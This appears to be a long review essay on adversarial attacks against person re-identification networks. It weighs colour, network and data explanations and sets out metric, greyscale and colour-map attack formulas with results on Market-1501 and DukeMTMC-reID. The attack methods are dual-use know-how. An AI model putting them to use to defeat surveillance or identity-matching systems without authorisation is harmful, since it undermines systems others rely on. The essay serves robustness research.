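For re-identification, this explanation is still an inference from another task, but one result from 2025 fits it. Bian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network that links images to text, on DukeMTMC-reID and gave it to the attacker. Their generator learned to disturb five attributes: upper clothes, lower clothes, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. When the attacker knew neither the target model nor the dataset, the drop rate rose from 40.3% without CLIP to 72.4% with it. CLIP's general image features alone raised it to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from features that many models share, and the attributes added the rest. Four of the five attributes have a colour, so the result could also support the colour explanation.

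The colour and brittle-pattern explanations could both be true. A network might use slight differences of shade that a perturbation easily reverses, which would be non-robust features made of colour. But a perturbation of 8 units is too small to reverse large differences, such as red against blue, at least in a system that measures them directly.

### Why the noise gathers on the upper body

Wang and colleagues also limited their attack to one-eighth of the pixels and recorded which pixels the generator selected across all the Market-1501 queries. These clustered in the top half of the image, around the upper body. They take this to mean that the upper body matters most for re-identification, and advise designers to protect it.

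Supporters of the colour explanation can point out that a jacket or shirt is usually the largest patch of distinctive colour in the picture. Those who blame the networks can reply that the map shows only where a network is sensitive, not whether the perturbation changed colour, brightness or texture there. The upper half of the image also contains the head, hair and bag straps.

The map does not closely match what is known about how useful colour is in each region. Psalta and colleagues' transformer reached 90.6% mAP on Market-1501 when given only lower-body colour labels and 90.3% when given only upper-body colour labels. The difference is too small to mean much, and a label may help most where a network extracts colour badly. Still, if attacks simply targeted the most useful colours, trousers should receive about as much noise as jackets.

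The position of the noise also seems to matter less than its pattern. At ε = 40, rank-1 accuracy under uniform random noise was 51.1% at random positions and 50.7% at the positions the generator had learned. For Gaussian noise, the figures were 81.9% and 79.4%. Noise that the generator had designed for the learned positions reduced rank-1 accuracy to 39.7%.

### Uneven data and a discarded classifier

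In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that re-identification has specific problems that methods borrowed from image classification ignore. One is that the training set has many images of some people and few of others, because the number depends on how often each person walked past the cameras. Market-1501 has about 17 training images per person on average, but the number varies widely. They found that accuracy also varies widely from person to person, and they blame the uneven data.

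The other data problem is repetition, because the images come from video and many pictures of a person are nearly identical frames from the same camera. These frames add little information, so a network learns less about how a person's appearance can vary than the number of images suggests. Gong and colleagues similarly criticise the narrow range of colours in training data, which makes the colour explanation partly an explanation about data.

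The last problem is the classifier, the final layer that engineers discard after training. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some of the protection from adversarial training lies in that layer and is lost with it. They tested this on CIFAR-10, where the classifier is normally kept. They adversarially trained a network, froze everything except the classifier, and retrained the classifier on ordinary images. PGD, the attack in the table, takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error.

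| Network | Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained | 87.3 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Retrained on ordinary images | 88.1 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 88.8 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Retrained on ordinary images | 89.2 | 50.2 |

Accuracy under attack fell by about three points in both networks, while ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The classifier provides some of the protection, but about 94% of the accuracy under attack remained after the change. The classifier's share may be different on Market-1501, which has 751 training identities, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten categories.

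The classifier test also shows only why adversarial training protects re-identification less well than it might, not why ordinary models are easy to attack. An ordinary model has almost no protection to begin with. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, a normally trained ResNet-50 had an mAP of 0.20% on Market-1501 under the strongest attack at ε = 8.

Changing the attacks used in adversarial training tests the objective more directly. On Market-1501, training with attacks on distances gave an mAP of 45.38% under the self metric attack, while training with attacks on the identity prediction gave 36.32%. Robustness is therefore noticeably lower when training protects something other than what the system later uses.

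The evidence on uneven data is thinner. Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate extra images for people who had few and for people seen mostly by one camera. Adding these images to adversarial training raised mAP under the strongest attack from 28.38% to 29.85% on Market-1501 and from 23.76% to 24.82% on DukeMTMC-reID. Under the self metric attack on DukeMTMC-reID, mAP fell from 40.40% to 39.44%. These changes are small, and they were measured on a model already trained against attacks. The results do not show how much balanced data would help a model without that training, though nothing in them suggests that it would prevent a collapse.

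### A model that compares only mean colour

An example with invented numbers helps to test the colour explanation. Suppose that a model uses only colour. It averages the red, green and blue values over the clothes and ranks the gallery by the straight-line distance between the averages. The query has a mean colour of (120, 60, 60), a dull red. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8, so the mean of each channel can also move by at most 8.

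The gallery has three images: the correct match, a stranger in similar clothes, and a stranger in blue. The attacker can move the query's mean colour to (112, 64, 66), which exactly matches the similarly dressed stranger, or to (112, 60, 68), which is as close to the blue clothes as the bound allows.

| Gallery image | Mean colour | Distance, no attack | Distance, query moved to (112, 64, 66) | Distance, query moved to (112, 60, 68) |
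|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | (126, 62, 58) | 6.6 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Similarly dressed stranger | (112, 64, 66) | 10.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Differently dressed stranger | (40, 60, 160) | 128.1 | 118.5 | 116.8 |

The similarly dressed stranger becomes the top match. A change of 2 units per channel would be enough, since it moves the query to (118, 62, 62), which is 7.5 from the stranger and 8.9 from the correct match. But the attacker cannot make the person in blue the top match, because the distance to that person falls only from 128 to 117, while the correct match is still within 18. The attacker would need a bound of about 44 to reverse that order, more than five times the one allowed.

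The same limit applies to everyone else in the gallery. A change of 8 in each of the three channels moves the mean colour by at most 8 × √3, or about 13.9. The correct match therefore ends up at most 20.5 from the query, and anyone who started more than about 34 away still ranks below it. A model that compared the mean colours of the torso and the legs separately would have the same protection for each part.

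An attack could still greatly lower such a model's rank-1 accuracy, because a large gallery contains many people in similar clothes, and any of them might rank above the correct match. But the correct matches would stay near the top, ahead of everyone in clearly different clothes. Real networks behave differently. In tests by Bouniot and colleagues, a bound of only 5 came close to reversing the whole ranking, so even people in clearly different clothes ranked ahead of the correct matches.

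Reliance on colour therefore explains the collapse only if the network also amplifies small changes, so that a shift of a few units moves the embedding as far as a change from a red jacket to a blue one. Training may encourage this, because the triplet loss requires the same margin however similar two people's clothes are, and a network could meet that requirement by magnifying slight differences of shade. This is a conjecture. If a network also magnifies slight differences of brightness or texture, colour has no special role in the attack, even though it has one in ordinary matching.

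### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers can run. The table states each explanation in its strong form, as the main cause of the vulnerability.

| Question | If colour is the cause | If networks are the cause | If data and objective are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an attack still work without the colour part of its perturbation? | Much less well | Yes | Yes, unless the brittle patterns are patterns of colour |
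| Do changes to colour alone do as much damage as changes of the same size to brightness? | More | About the same | Depends on which patterns predicted identity in training |
| Does a model that relies less on colour resist attacks? | Yes | Hardly | Only if its new training also removes other brittle patterns |
| Does a very different network with the same data and objective resist attacks? | Only if it relies less on colour | It may | No |
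| Does the same network resist attacks after training on better data or with another objective? | Only if it relies less on colour | Hardly | Yes |

Adversarial training already provides some evidence on the last question. It changes the images a network learns from but not the network's design, and it raises accuracy under attack from almost nothing to a useful level. That is hard to explain if the weakness is built into the networks. But it does not show which feature of ordinary training images causes the weakness, since training on attacked images discourages a network from using any brittle pattern, whether of colour, brightness or texture.

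For all five questions, the attacker must prepare a new perturbation for each model under test. A perturbation made for an ordinary model may fail on a greyscale-trained one only because the two have learned different features, which would make the greyscale-trained model look more robust than it is.

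## Whether ordinary pixel attacks work by changing colour

Most attacks on re-identification can change any pixel value in either direction, and they are not designed to target colour. Gong and colleagues argue that these attacks still do their damage mainly by changing colour, and they designed an attack to exploit this. Whether they are right depends on how the attacks choose their changes and how much of the resulting noise is colour.

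### The iterative metric attack

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, adapted a standard attack on image classifiers. The original attack increases a classifier's error. Their version increases D, the squared straight-line distance between the embedding of the attacked image and that of a reference image of the same person. It starts from the unaltered image x and repeats one step:

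x′₀ = x

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(∂D/∂x′ₙ))

Each entry of the derivative ∂D/∂x′ₙ is the rate at which D grows as one pixel value rises. The sign function turns each entry into +1 or −1, α is the step size, and clip keeps each value within ε of the original. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, α is 1 and ε is 5. If the derivative stays positive, the value rises to 125 in five steps and stays there. If the derivative then turns negative, the value drops to 124.

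The sign function discards the size of the derivative, so in one step a pixel value that hardly affects the embedding moves as far as one that affects it strongly. The attack therefore cannot, for instance, put most of its change into the blue channel. It sets only whether red, green and blue go up or down at each pixel, and these directions determine how much of the noise is colour.

Bai and colleagues attacked the gallery images of Market-1501, using the queries as references, with an ε of 5 and about six steps of size 1. This reduced the mAP of a ResNet-50 from 77.52% to 0.37%. A single step of size 5 left an mAP of 7.05%, so recalculating the gradient at each step makes the attack much stronger. When they attacked the network's identity prediction instead of the distance between images, mAP was still 52.93%. An image can be assigned to a different training identity while staying about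 as far from other images as before.

They also tried a version with momentum, which adds up the derivatives from successive steps:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + (∂D/∂x′ₙ) / ‖∂D/∂x′ₙ‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, so every step contributes equally to the total. The attack then changes the image by α · sign(gₙ₊₁). Bai and colleagues set μ to 1, which gives early derivatives as much weight as recent ones. Momentum made the white-box attack slightly weaker, leaving an mAP of 0.76% instead of 0.37%, but the perturbations transferred better to other networks.

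### The self metric attack

The self metric attack of Bouniot and colleagues uses the attacked image as its own reference. But the squared distance between an image and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the derivative is zero as well and gives the attack no direction. The self metric attack therefore begins with random noise η, no larger than ε:

x′₀ = x + η

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(∂D(f(x′ₙ), f(x))/∂x′ₙ))

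where f(x) is the embedding of x. The noise moves the embedding slightly, and each step then moves it further from where it started.

Moving an image's embedding away from the original also moves it away from the correct matches, because straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. If the attacked image ends up 1.3 from the original and a correct match lies 0.5 from the original, the attacked image is at least 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 from the match. But Bouniot and colleagues point out that the embedding may move into a region with no other people, and it must then travel further before the ranking changes.

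An attacker who has the model can do about as well with a single image as with two. On Market-1501, a ResNet-50 trained with the identity-classification loss had an mAP of 76.02% when the system ranked images by straight-line distance. The self metric attack, which uses one image, cut this to 2.34% with ε = 5 and 15 steps of size 1. The iterative metric attack, which also uses another image of the person, cut it to 3.20%. With cosine distance, the self metric attack left an mAP of 0.26% and the iterative metric attack left 0.21%. The self metric attack took 250 seconds for all 3,368 queries on one graphics card.

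### The local transformation attack

Gong and colleagues kept this scheme but replaced the noise with a change of colour. At every step, their local transformation attack makes a new copy of the original image and turns a randomly placed rectangle in it grey. It then moves the attacked image's embedding away from that of the copy:

x̂ₙ = LGT(x)

gₙ₊₁ = θ · gₙ + Δₙ / ‖Δₙ‖₁

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁))

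LGT (local greyscale transformation) makes the partly grey copy x̂ₙ. Δₙ is the derivative of the squared distance between the embeddings of x′ₙ and x̂ₙ, and θ has the same role as μ in the momentum attack. Gong and colleagues set θ to 1. Their published formula takes the derivative with respect to the embedding, but this must be a mistake, since the update changes pixel values and needs a derivative for each one. The attack can start from the unaltered image because the grey rectangle already makes the copy's embedding different from the image's.

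The reference is a partly grey copy of the original, so the two differ only in colour. The attack's first step moves the embedding directly away from the reference's embedding, in a direction that is related to colour. But the perturbation is not limited to colour. The attack changes whichever pixel values move the embedding fastest in that direction, and this may alter brightness or texture. After a few steps, the attacked image's embedding is probably far from those of both the original and the reference, and the small difference between those two hardly affects the direction any more.

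### Grey rectangles or varied references

Gong and colleagues tested the attacks on queries with ε = 5 and 15 steps of size 1. The table gives rank-1 accuracy and mAP for a normally trained model.

| Attack | Reference | Market-1501: rank-1 / mAP | DukeMTMC-reID: rank-1 / mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.4 / 72.1 | 78.7 / 62.3 |
| Self metric attack | The image itself, with noise | 15.7 / 11.1 | 15.0 / 10.4 |
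| Local transformation attack | One grey-rectangle copy throughout | 15.7 / 11.0 | – |
| Local transformation attack | A new grey-rectangle copy at each step | 13.3 / 9.6 | 13.0 / 9.2 |
| Iterative metric attack | Other images of the person | 8.1 / 4.3 | 10.1 / 5.8 |

They conclude from the Market-1501 results that attacking colour features is more aggressive than the self metric attack. The difference is 2.4 points of rank-1 accuracy, or about 80 of the 3,368 queries. It was similar on DukeMTMC-reID, so it probably isn't specific to Market-1501. But the difference disappeared when the attack used the same grey rectangle as its reference at every step. A single colour-based reference did no more damage than random noise, and the attack improved only when it used a new reference at each step.

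A likely reason is that the attack adds up the derivatives from all its steps. When the references change, the sum favours pixel changes that work against many of them over changes that suit only one. Any varied set of references might help in the same way. Gong and colleagues did not report a control for this, such as a self metric attack that draws new noise at each step and uses momentum, or a local transformation attack that blurs or darkens the rectangle instead of turning it grey. If those attacks also reached 13.3%, the greyness would have contributed nothing.

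The gain of 1.5 points is also small compared with the difference between laboratories' results. Bouniot and colleagues' self metric attack reduced a classification-trained ResNet-50 to an mAP of 2.34% or less. In Gong and colleagues' test, with the same bound, step size and number of steps, it left an mAP of 11.1%. Differences in how the models were trained may explain this gap of nearly nine points, but a gap that large makes it hard to conclude much from a 1.5-point gain.

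The iterative metric attack, which uses no grey reference, did the most damage on both datasets. Yet in Gong and colleagues' ranked lists for one query, it disturbed colour matching least. If these attacks worked by changing colour, the most damaging attack should have disturbed colour matching most, though a single query is weak evidence.

### How much of any noise is colour

Attacks disturb colour, as Gong and colleagues observe, but so does almost any noise that changes red, green and blue separately. The table shows how one pixel changes, using the standard conversion, when each channel moves by the full bound of 5. The four remaining patterns have the opposite signs throughout.

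| Change in red, green, blue | Luminance (Y) | Blue difference (Cb) | Red difference (Cr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +5, +5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| +5, +5, −5 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 0.8 |
| +5, −5, +5 | −0.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| −5, +5, +5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −5.0 |

Only the first pattern leaves colour unchanged. If the directions were random and independent, all the patterns would be equally common, and the mean squared change would be 11.2 in Y, 9.7 in Cb and 10.8 in Cr, or 35% in luminance and 65% in chrominance. An attack that did not target colour would therefore still put about two-thirds of its noise into chrominance by this measure, so coloured speckle in a perturbation is not evidence that the attack works through colour.

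An attack favours luminance if it usually moves red, green and blue in the same direction, and chrominance if it usually moves them in opposite directions. The percentages depend on the scale of Cb and Cr, so they are meaningful only when compared with the 35% for random noise measured on the same scale.

### Measurements on other networks

Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, measured how much attacks on image classifiers change luminance and colour. They attacked 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and compared the attacked images with the originals channel by channel. For a DenseNet-121 under a single-step attack with ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 6.40 in luminance, and 4.27 and 4.30 in the colour channels Cb and Cr. Luminance therefore accounted for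 about 53% of the total squared distance. It had the largest distance in every image under all three types of attack.

The exact figures are uncertain. The conversion from RGB is linear, so quadrupling the perturbation should quadruple the distances. When Pestana and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.04, the distances in red, green and blue roughly quadrupled, from 0.26 to about 1.01, but the luminance distance rose only from 6.40 to 8.10. Rounding or some other step in the conversion has probably distorted the figures, and the true share of luminance could be higher or lower than 53%.

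*Perception Matters* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) also found that an ordinary attack changed luminance more than colour, in this case on networks that detect computer-generated faces. With a single-step attack at ε = 5.5, the variance of the perturbation was 15.5 in luminance, 4.8 in Cb and 5.7 in Cr, so luminance had about 60% of the total. If each of the three colour channels had moved up or down at random, independently of the others, the variances would have been about 10, 9 and 10 under the conversion the paper used. The paper's figures also imply that any two of the channels moved in the same direction at 71% to 74% of pixels, against 50% by chance.

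These attacks therefore put more of their noise in luminance than in colour, though a good deal of it is still colour. Pestana and colleagues argue that luminance contains most of an image's shape and texture, which networks trained on ImageNet rely on more than colour, so an efficient attack mostly changes luminance because the network is more sensitive to it. *Chroma Clues* (2026) supports the point about sensitivity with a test in which random noise in luminance changed LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that compares a network's internal features, far more than equally large noise in chrominance.

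Where the noise lies does not settle which part of it does the damage. Three other tests address that more directly:

- Pestana and colleagues ran attacks that changed only luminance. At ε = 0.004, an iterative attack on a ResNet succeeded on 97.7% of images when it changed luminance alone and 80.1% when it could change everything.
- They also built a defence that repairs only the luminance of an attacked image and leaves the attacker's changes to Cb and Cr in place. At ε = 0.01 and 0.02, it did as well as or better than competing defences that process the whole image. The remaining colour noise evidently did little harm.
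- Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, split perturbations into fine and coarse patterns in each channel, kept a third of them, and varied how many of those came from luminance. Transfer to other classifiers rose steadily with luminance's share and fell as the share of either chrominance channel grew.

The first result is weaker evidence for luminance than it appears. An unrestricted attack can use any luminance-only perturbation within the bound, so a well-run one can never do worse. Pestana and colleagues' luminance attack took very small steps until it succeeded, while the comparison attack seems to have been weak. The comparison attack succeeded on 90.6% of images at ε = 0.01, but elsewhere in the paper the same type of attack reduced the same ResNet's accuracy on the same images to zero. The test shows that changing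 luminance alone can fool a classifier, but showing that this works better than changing colour would require comparison with a chrominance-only attack.

Wu and colleagues made that comparison, and it clearly favours luminance. But they measured only transfer, and they equalised the budgets by the number of patterns the attack could use rather than by the change allowed in each pixel value. Chrominance could be more useful in a white-box attack than it was in their tests.

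Attacks restricted to colour have had mixed results. In *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020), a single-step attack that held luminance roughly constant generally failed to fool a classifier. An iterative attack might have succeeded, since iterative attacks are much stronger. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that moves chrominance values within an image without changing luminance. It fooled classifiers, though less often than a strong attack on all pixel values. Changing colour alone can therefore be enough to fool a network, even one that depends more on texture.

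Wang, Ding and colleagues also tried an attack that could change each chrominance channel by up to 6 but luminance by only 2.5. Against seven detectors, it succeeded 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary iterative attack with a bound of 6 on red, green and blue. Computer-generated faces have telltale colour statistics, so colour may be a good target for attacks on these detectors, but the comparison does not show that colour does more damage for the same change in pixel values. The two attacks were not the same size. Under the conversion they used, a change of 2.5 in luminance and 6 in Cb can move a pixel's blue value by 15 units. The comparison was fair for their aim of making perturbations that people would not notice, because the eye tolerates larger changes in colour than in brightness.

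### Why re-identification may differ

All these measurements come from other tasks, and Pestana and colleagues' explanation for classifiers could imply the opposite for re-identification. If an attack mostly changes what the network is most sensitive to, and a re-identification network is more sensitive to colour than a classifier is, more of the perturbation should go into chrominance. Ordinary re-identification networks may be that sensitive to colour, since they lose most of their accuracy on greyscale images.

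An attack changes pixel values by only a few units, and a network's response to such small changes can differ from its response to losing colour altogether. Most re-identification networks, including Gong and colleagues' models, also start from weights trained on ImageNet. Their early layers probably keep much of a classifier's sensitivity to fine brightness patterns, even after later training has taught the network to match clothes by colour.

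Networks that match ordinary images to near-infrared ones offer some indirect evidence. Near-infrared images have no hue, so these networks cannot match clothes by colour. In *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that models for ordinary images learn the colour of clothes while cross-modality models do not, but this is an untested premise of their method. Their attack lowered average mAP by between 24.4% and 62.7% across four kinds of search, which covered both types of model and a third type that combines several kinds of image. So an attack can succeed against a network that relies little on colour, though it may still use colour against a network that depends on it.

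### Confining the same attack to luminance or to chrominance

The direct test is to run one attack on one re-identification network three times, first without restriction, then changing only luminance, then changing only chrominance. The self metric attack would suit this test because it needs no second image and Bouniot and colleagues have published their code.

The luminance-only and chrominance-only versions of an attack must each calculate their own perturbation. Splitting a finished perturbation into luminance and chrominance parts and adding each to the image separately gives parts of different sizes, and the chrominance part can exceed the bound. For example, if an attack with ε = 5 changes a pixel by (+5, +5, −5), the luminance part is +3.9 in each channel. This leaves a chrominance part of about (+1.1, +1.1, −8.9), which changes the blue value by nearly nine units. Splitting also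 tests only the perturbation found by an unrestricted attack, and a restricted attack could find a different one.

For the luminance version, the attack adds the same number d to red, green and blue at each pixel. Its derivative is the sum of the derivatives for the three channels, and each step moves d by α in the direction of that sum, up to the bound ε. For the chrominance version, the three changes must satisfy

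0.299 δR + 0.587 δG + 0.114 δB = 0

with none of them larger than ε. Each step picks the allowed change that raises the distance D fastest.

Using the same ε does not make the luminance and chrominance versions exactly equal. At ε = 5, a luminance change of (5, 5, 5) has a straight-line length of 8.7, while the longest possible chrominance change, (5, −3.5, 5), has a length of 7.9. However, the chrominance version can choose two numbers at each pixel and the luminance version only one. The fairest report would give results for both equal ε and equal length, and would treat very dark and very light clothes separately. A near-black pixel can hardly change colour at constant luminance, since some channel would have to fall below zero, but it can still become lighter.

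The size of the perturbation also affects whether the test can show a difference between the two restricted attacks. At ε = 5, the unrestricted attack already takes mAP close to zero. Both restricted versions might do the same, and would then look equally effective even if one needed only a fifth of the perturbation. Starting from very small bounds, perhaps half a unit, and finding the ε at which each version halves mAP could reveal such a difference. An image stored in whole numbers can't hold changes smaller than one unit, but such changes can still be used to measure a network's sensitivity. Random noise of the same size and type would show how much of each effect comes from optimising the perturbation.

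If attacks through chrominance needed a much smaller bound than attacks through luminance, ordinary attacks would probably work through colour, and Gong and colleagues would be largely right. Similar bounds would mean that the network amplifies small changes of every kind. If luminance attacks needed a clearly smaller bound, as in the classifier results, a network could match people largely by colour and still be easiest to attack through brightness. Repeating the test on networks that rely on colour to different degrees, such as an ordinary ResNet-50 and CASE-Net, would further test the colour explanation. If it is correct, the advantage of chrominance should grow with a network's dependence on colour.

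## What attacks that change only colour achieve

The attacks described so far can change each pixel separately, so their noise mixes colour and brightness. An attack that shifts the colours of a whole image without adding noise comes closer to testing colour by itself. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022) tried this on re-identification networks in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* and compared it with noise of the same maximum size. Their colour attack usually did less damage than noise to the network they prepared it on, but it sometimes worked much better on a network they had not used to prepare it.

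### How the colour map works

The attack comes from Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, who devised it for image classifiers. A single function f replaces every colour with a nearby one:

(R′, G′, B′) = f(R, G, B)

The attack may change each channel by at most ε. A pixel's new colour depends only on its old colour, not on its position, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. A plain red jacket becomes a plain jacket in a slightly different red.

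There are about 16.8 million possible colours, too many to learn a separate shift for each, so Yang and colleagues learn f only on a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 (15,625) colours. For any other colour they use trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the values at the eight surrounding grid points. On an evenly spaced grid, neighbouring points are about 10.6 units apart on each channel. A red value of 100 lies between the grid points at 95.6 and 106.3, about 41% of the way along. If f raises the lower point by 8 and the upper one by 4, it raises the value of 100 by 0.59 × 8 + 0.41 × 4, or about 6.4.

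Yang and colleagues learn the grid values by reversing the triplet loss, much as the mis-ranking attack does. The attacker learns the map once from training images and then applies it to every new query.

Yang and colleagues chose the colour map because it resembles a change of camera, which often lowers re-identification accuracy.

They compared the map with a fixed noise pattern δ, which they learned with the same loss and added to every image:

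x′ = x + δ

The pattern changes a given position by the same amount whatever colour is there. It can put speckle on a plain jacket, which the colour map cannot do, but it cannot treat red jackets differently from blue ones. Both attacks altered only the queries, with ε = 8.

### Damage to the network under attack

The main target was IDE, a ResNet-50 trained to classify identities. On DukeMTMC-reID, its mAP fell from 66.7% to 18.5% under the colour map and to 2.5% under the noise. The colour map shifted colours by at most 8 units, about 3% of the scale.

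The difference was smaller for PCB, which processes the image in strips. Its mAP on DukeMTMC-reID fell from 68.0% to 19.8% with the colour map and to 13.5% with noise. On Market-1501 the colour map reduced mAP slightly more than noise did, to 26.2% compared with 27.5%.

The damage from the colour map is closer to what the hypothetical model that compares mean colours would suffer, with the correct matches still ranked fairly near the top. An mAP of 18.5% is consistent with that, though it does not show which people were ranked above which. The near-total collapse in performance under noise is harder to explain this way.

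Yang and colleagues did not report a control using a random colour map of the same size. If a random shift of up to 8 units also greatly reduced the network's accuracy, the weakness would be an ordinary sensitivity to lighting and cameras, and the attacker's optimisation would have added little.

### Transfer to other networks

Yang and colleagues then tested attacks on networks they had not used to prepare the attacks. The table gives mAP on Market-1501 for every pairing they report with IDE or PCB as the target. AGW is a stronger re-identification network.

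| Attack prepared on | Network attacked | No attack | Colour map | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE | IDE | 78.2 | 28.5 | 2.6 |
| PCB | IDE | 78.2 | 26.4 | 33.9 |
| AGW | IDE | 78.2 | 37.6 | 8.4 |
| PCB | PCB | 76.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| IDE | PCB | 76.7 | 29.1 | 55.6 |

PCB's mAP was 55.6% under noise prepared on IDE, about twice its mAP under noise prepared on PCB itself. Its mAP was 29.1% under the colour map prepared on IDE, close to the 26.2% under its own map. PCB's map lowered IDE's mAP slightly more than IDE's own map did. The maps were just as interchangeable on DukeMTMC-reID, where PCB's mAP was 21.2% under IDE's map and 19.8% under its own, and IDE's was 18.4% under PCB's map and 18.5% under its own.

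IDE and PCB therefore seem vulnerable to much the same colour shifts. This may be because they were trained on the same images, which show each person's clothes under only a few cameras, so neither network learns to ignore other small colour shifts. The noise probably depends more on how a particular network responds to fine patterns. PCB also divides the figure into strips, which may make it harder to disturb with noise designed for a network that looks at the whole figure.

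The colour map does not always transfer better than noise. When both were prepared on AGW and tested on IDE, noise reduced mAP to 8.4% on Market-1501 and 2.5% on DukeMTMC-reID, while the colour map reduced it to 37.6% and 28.3%. The colour map's results vary less across pairs of networks, with mAP between 26% and 38% on Market-1501. All three networks use ResNet-50 to extract features, so PCB is an unseen architecture only in a limited sense. These experiments do not show whether the map would transfer to a transformer.

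Noise can transfer better than the fixed pattern did. *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (Subramanyam, 2023) trained a generator to make new noise for each image, masking the parts of the image that matter most to one network so that the noise would not depend too much on that network. At ε = 8, noise from a generator trained against AlignedReID on Market-1501 cut PCB's mAP on DukeMTMC-reID from 69.9% to 18.0%. Yang and colleagues' colour map, prepared on IDE with Market-1501, left their PCB with an mAP of 23.5% on the same dataset. The two tests used different source networks and extra data, so the five-point difference means little, but they show that good transfer is not limited to colour attacks.

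### Transfer to other datasets

The noise attack was clearly stronger than the colour attack when the dataset changed but the network design stayed the same. Yang and colleagues prepared both attacks on an IDE network trained on DukeMTMC-reID and used them against an IDE network trained on Market-1501. The noise reduced mAP to 3.1%, close to the 2.6% for noise prepared on Market-1501. The colour map reduced it to 37.3%, compared with 28.5% for a map prepared on Market-1501.

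The colour map may have lost strength because its effect depends on which colours the two datasets contain and how their cameras record them. A colour shift that makes a network confuse people's clothes in one dataset may have less effect in the other. Noise does not depend on clothing colours in this way, and networks of the same design may respond to the same fine patterns even after training on different images.

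This result was weaker for PCB. Between DukeMTMC-reID and Market-1501, the map and the noise did similar damage, with 26.3% for the map and 29.4% for the noise in one direction, and 23.0% and 22.2% in the other. On MSMT17, the noise worked better against both network designs.

An attacker who knows neither the network nor the dataset faces both changes at once. The table gives mAP for this case, including results for the mis-ranking attack, which Yang and colleagues also ran.

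| Prepared on | Attacked | No attack | Colour map | Fixed noise | Mis-ranking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE, Market-1501 | PCB, DukeMTMC-reID | 68.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| IDE, DukeMTMC-reID | PCB, Market-1501 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 39.7 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | IDE, DukeMTMC-reID | 66.7 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 45.9 |
| PCB, DukeMTMC-reID | IDE, Market-1501 | 78.2 | 37.4 | 33.4 | 49.5 |

The colour map does much better than the fixed noise only when IDE is the source and PCB the target. With the roles reversed, the two attacks perform about equally.

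The transfer results suggest that these networks have two weaknesses. They are sensitive to small, uniform colour shifts, which supports the view that dependence on colour makes them easier to attack. IDE and PCB share this sensitivity, though it varies somewhat with the dataset. The networks are also sensitive to fine patterns, which fits the view that the vulnerability comes from the networks themselves. This second sensitivity persists across datasets but may not carry over to a different network, and attackers can do more damage with it when they know the network.

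### Combining the colour map with noise

Yang and colleagues also applied the map and then added the noise, keeping the total change within the same ε of 8:

x′ = f(x) + δ

Combining the map and the noise worked better than either alone against the network under attack, leaving IDE with an mAP of 1.6% on DukeMTMC-reID. The combination also worked better when attacks made on PCB were used against IDE on Market-1501, leaving an mAP of 15.0%, compared with 26.4% for the map alone and 33.9% for the noise alone.

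They then trained the attack with meta-learning, which is meant to favour changes that also work on unfamiliar images. At each step they adjusted the attack on real images, tested the adjusted version on artificial people from the PersonX dataset, and used both results to update the original. This made the colour map stronger in most tests. The mAP of IDE on DukeMTMC-reID fell to 12.1% instead of 18.5%, and that of PCB, under a map prepared on IDE, fell to 10.7% instead of 21.2%.

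The same training made the noise transfer slightly worse from IDE to PCB, and adding that noise to the colour map weakened the attack. PCB scored 15.8% on DukeMTMC-reID under the combined attack, against 10.7% under the colour map alone. The noise and the colour map share one bound on how much the image can change, so noise that does not transfer probably uses up change that the colour map could have used better.

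With meta-learning, the combined attack lowered IDE's mAP on Market-1501 further as the size of the change, ε, increased. The mAP was 70.5% at ε = 1, 47.3% at ε = 2, 7.5% at ε = 4 and 0.4% at ε = 8. Yang and colleagues report that people begin to notice the changes above ε = 8.

In one example search from Yang and colleagues, PCB found the right person despite the map, the noise and the two combined. The person wore pink, which they suggest cancels the effect of the perturbation. A model that matches by colour would behave like this if few other people wore pink, since a shift of 8 units would not bring anyone else close. But this is a single query, and the noise attack also failed on it.

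### Changes in brightness and texture

The name "colour attack" is slightly misleading, because the map can also change brightness, for instance by raising red, green and blue together. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that RGB does not separate brightness from hue.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 show that an attack of this kind can greatly reduce accuracy through changes in brightness alone. The RGB version of the map reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%. They then trained a classifier that first converts every image to greyscale, so that only changes in brightness could reach the network. The attack still reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 5.3%.

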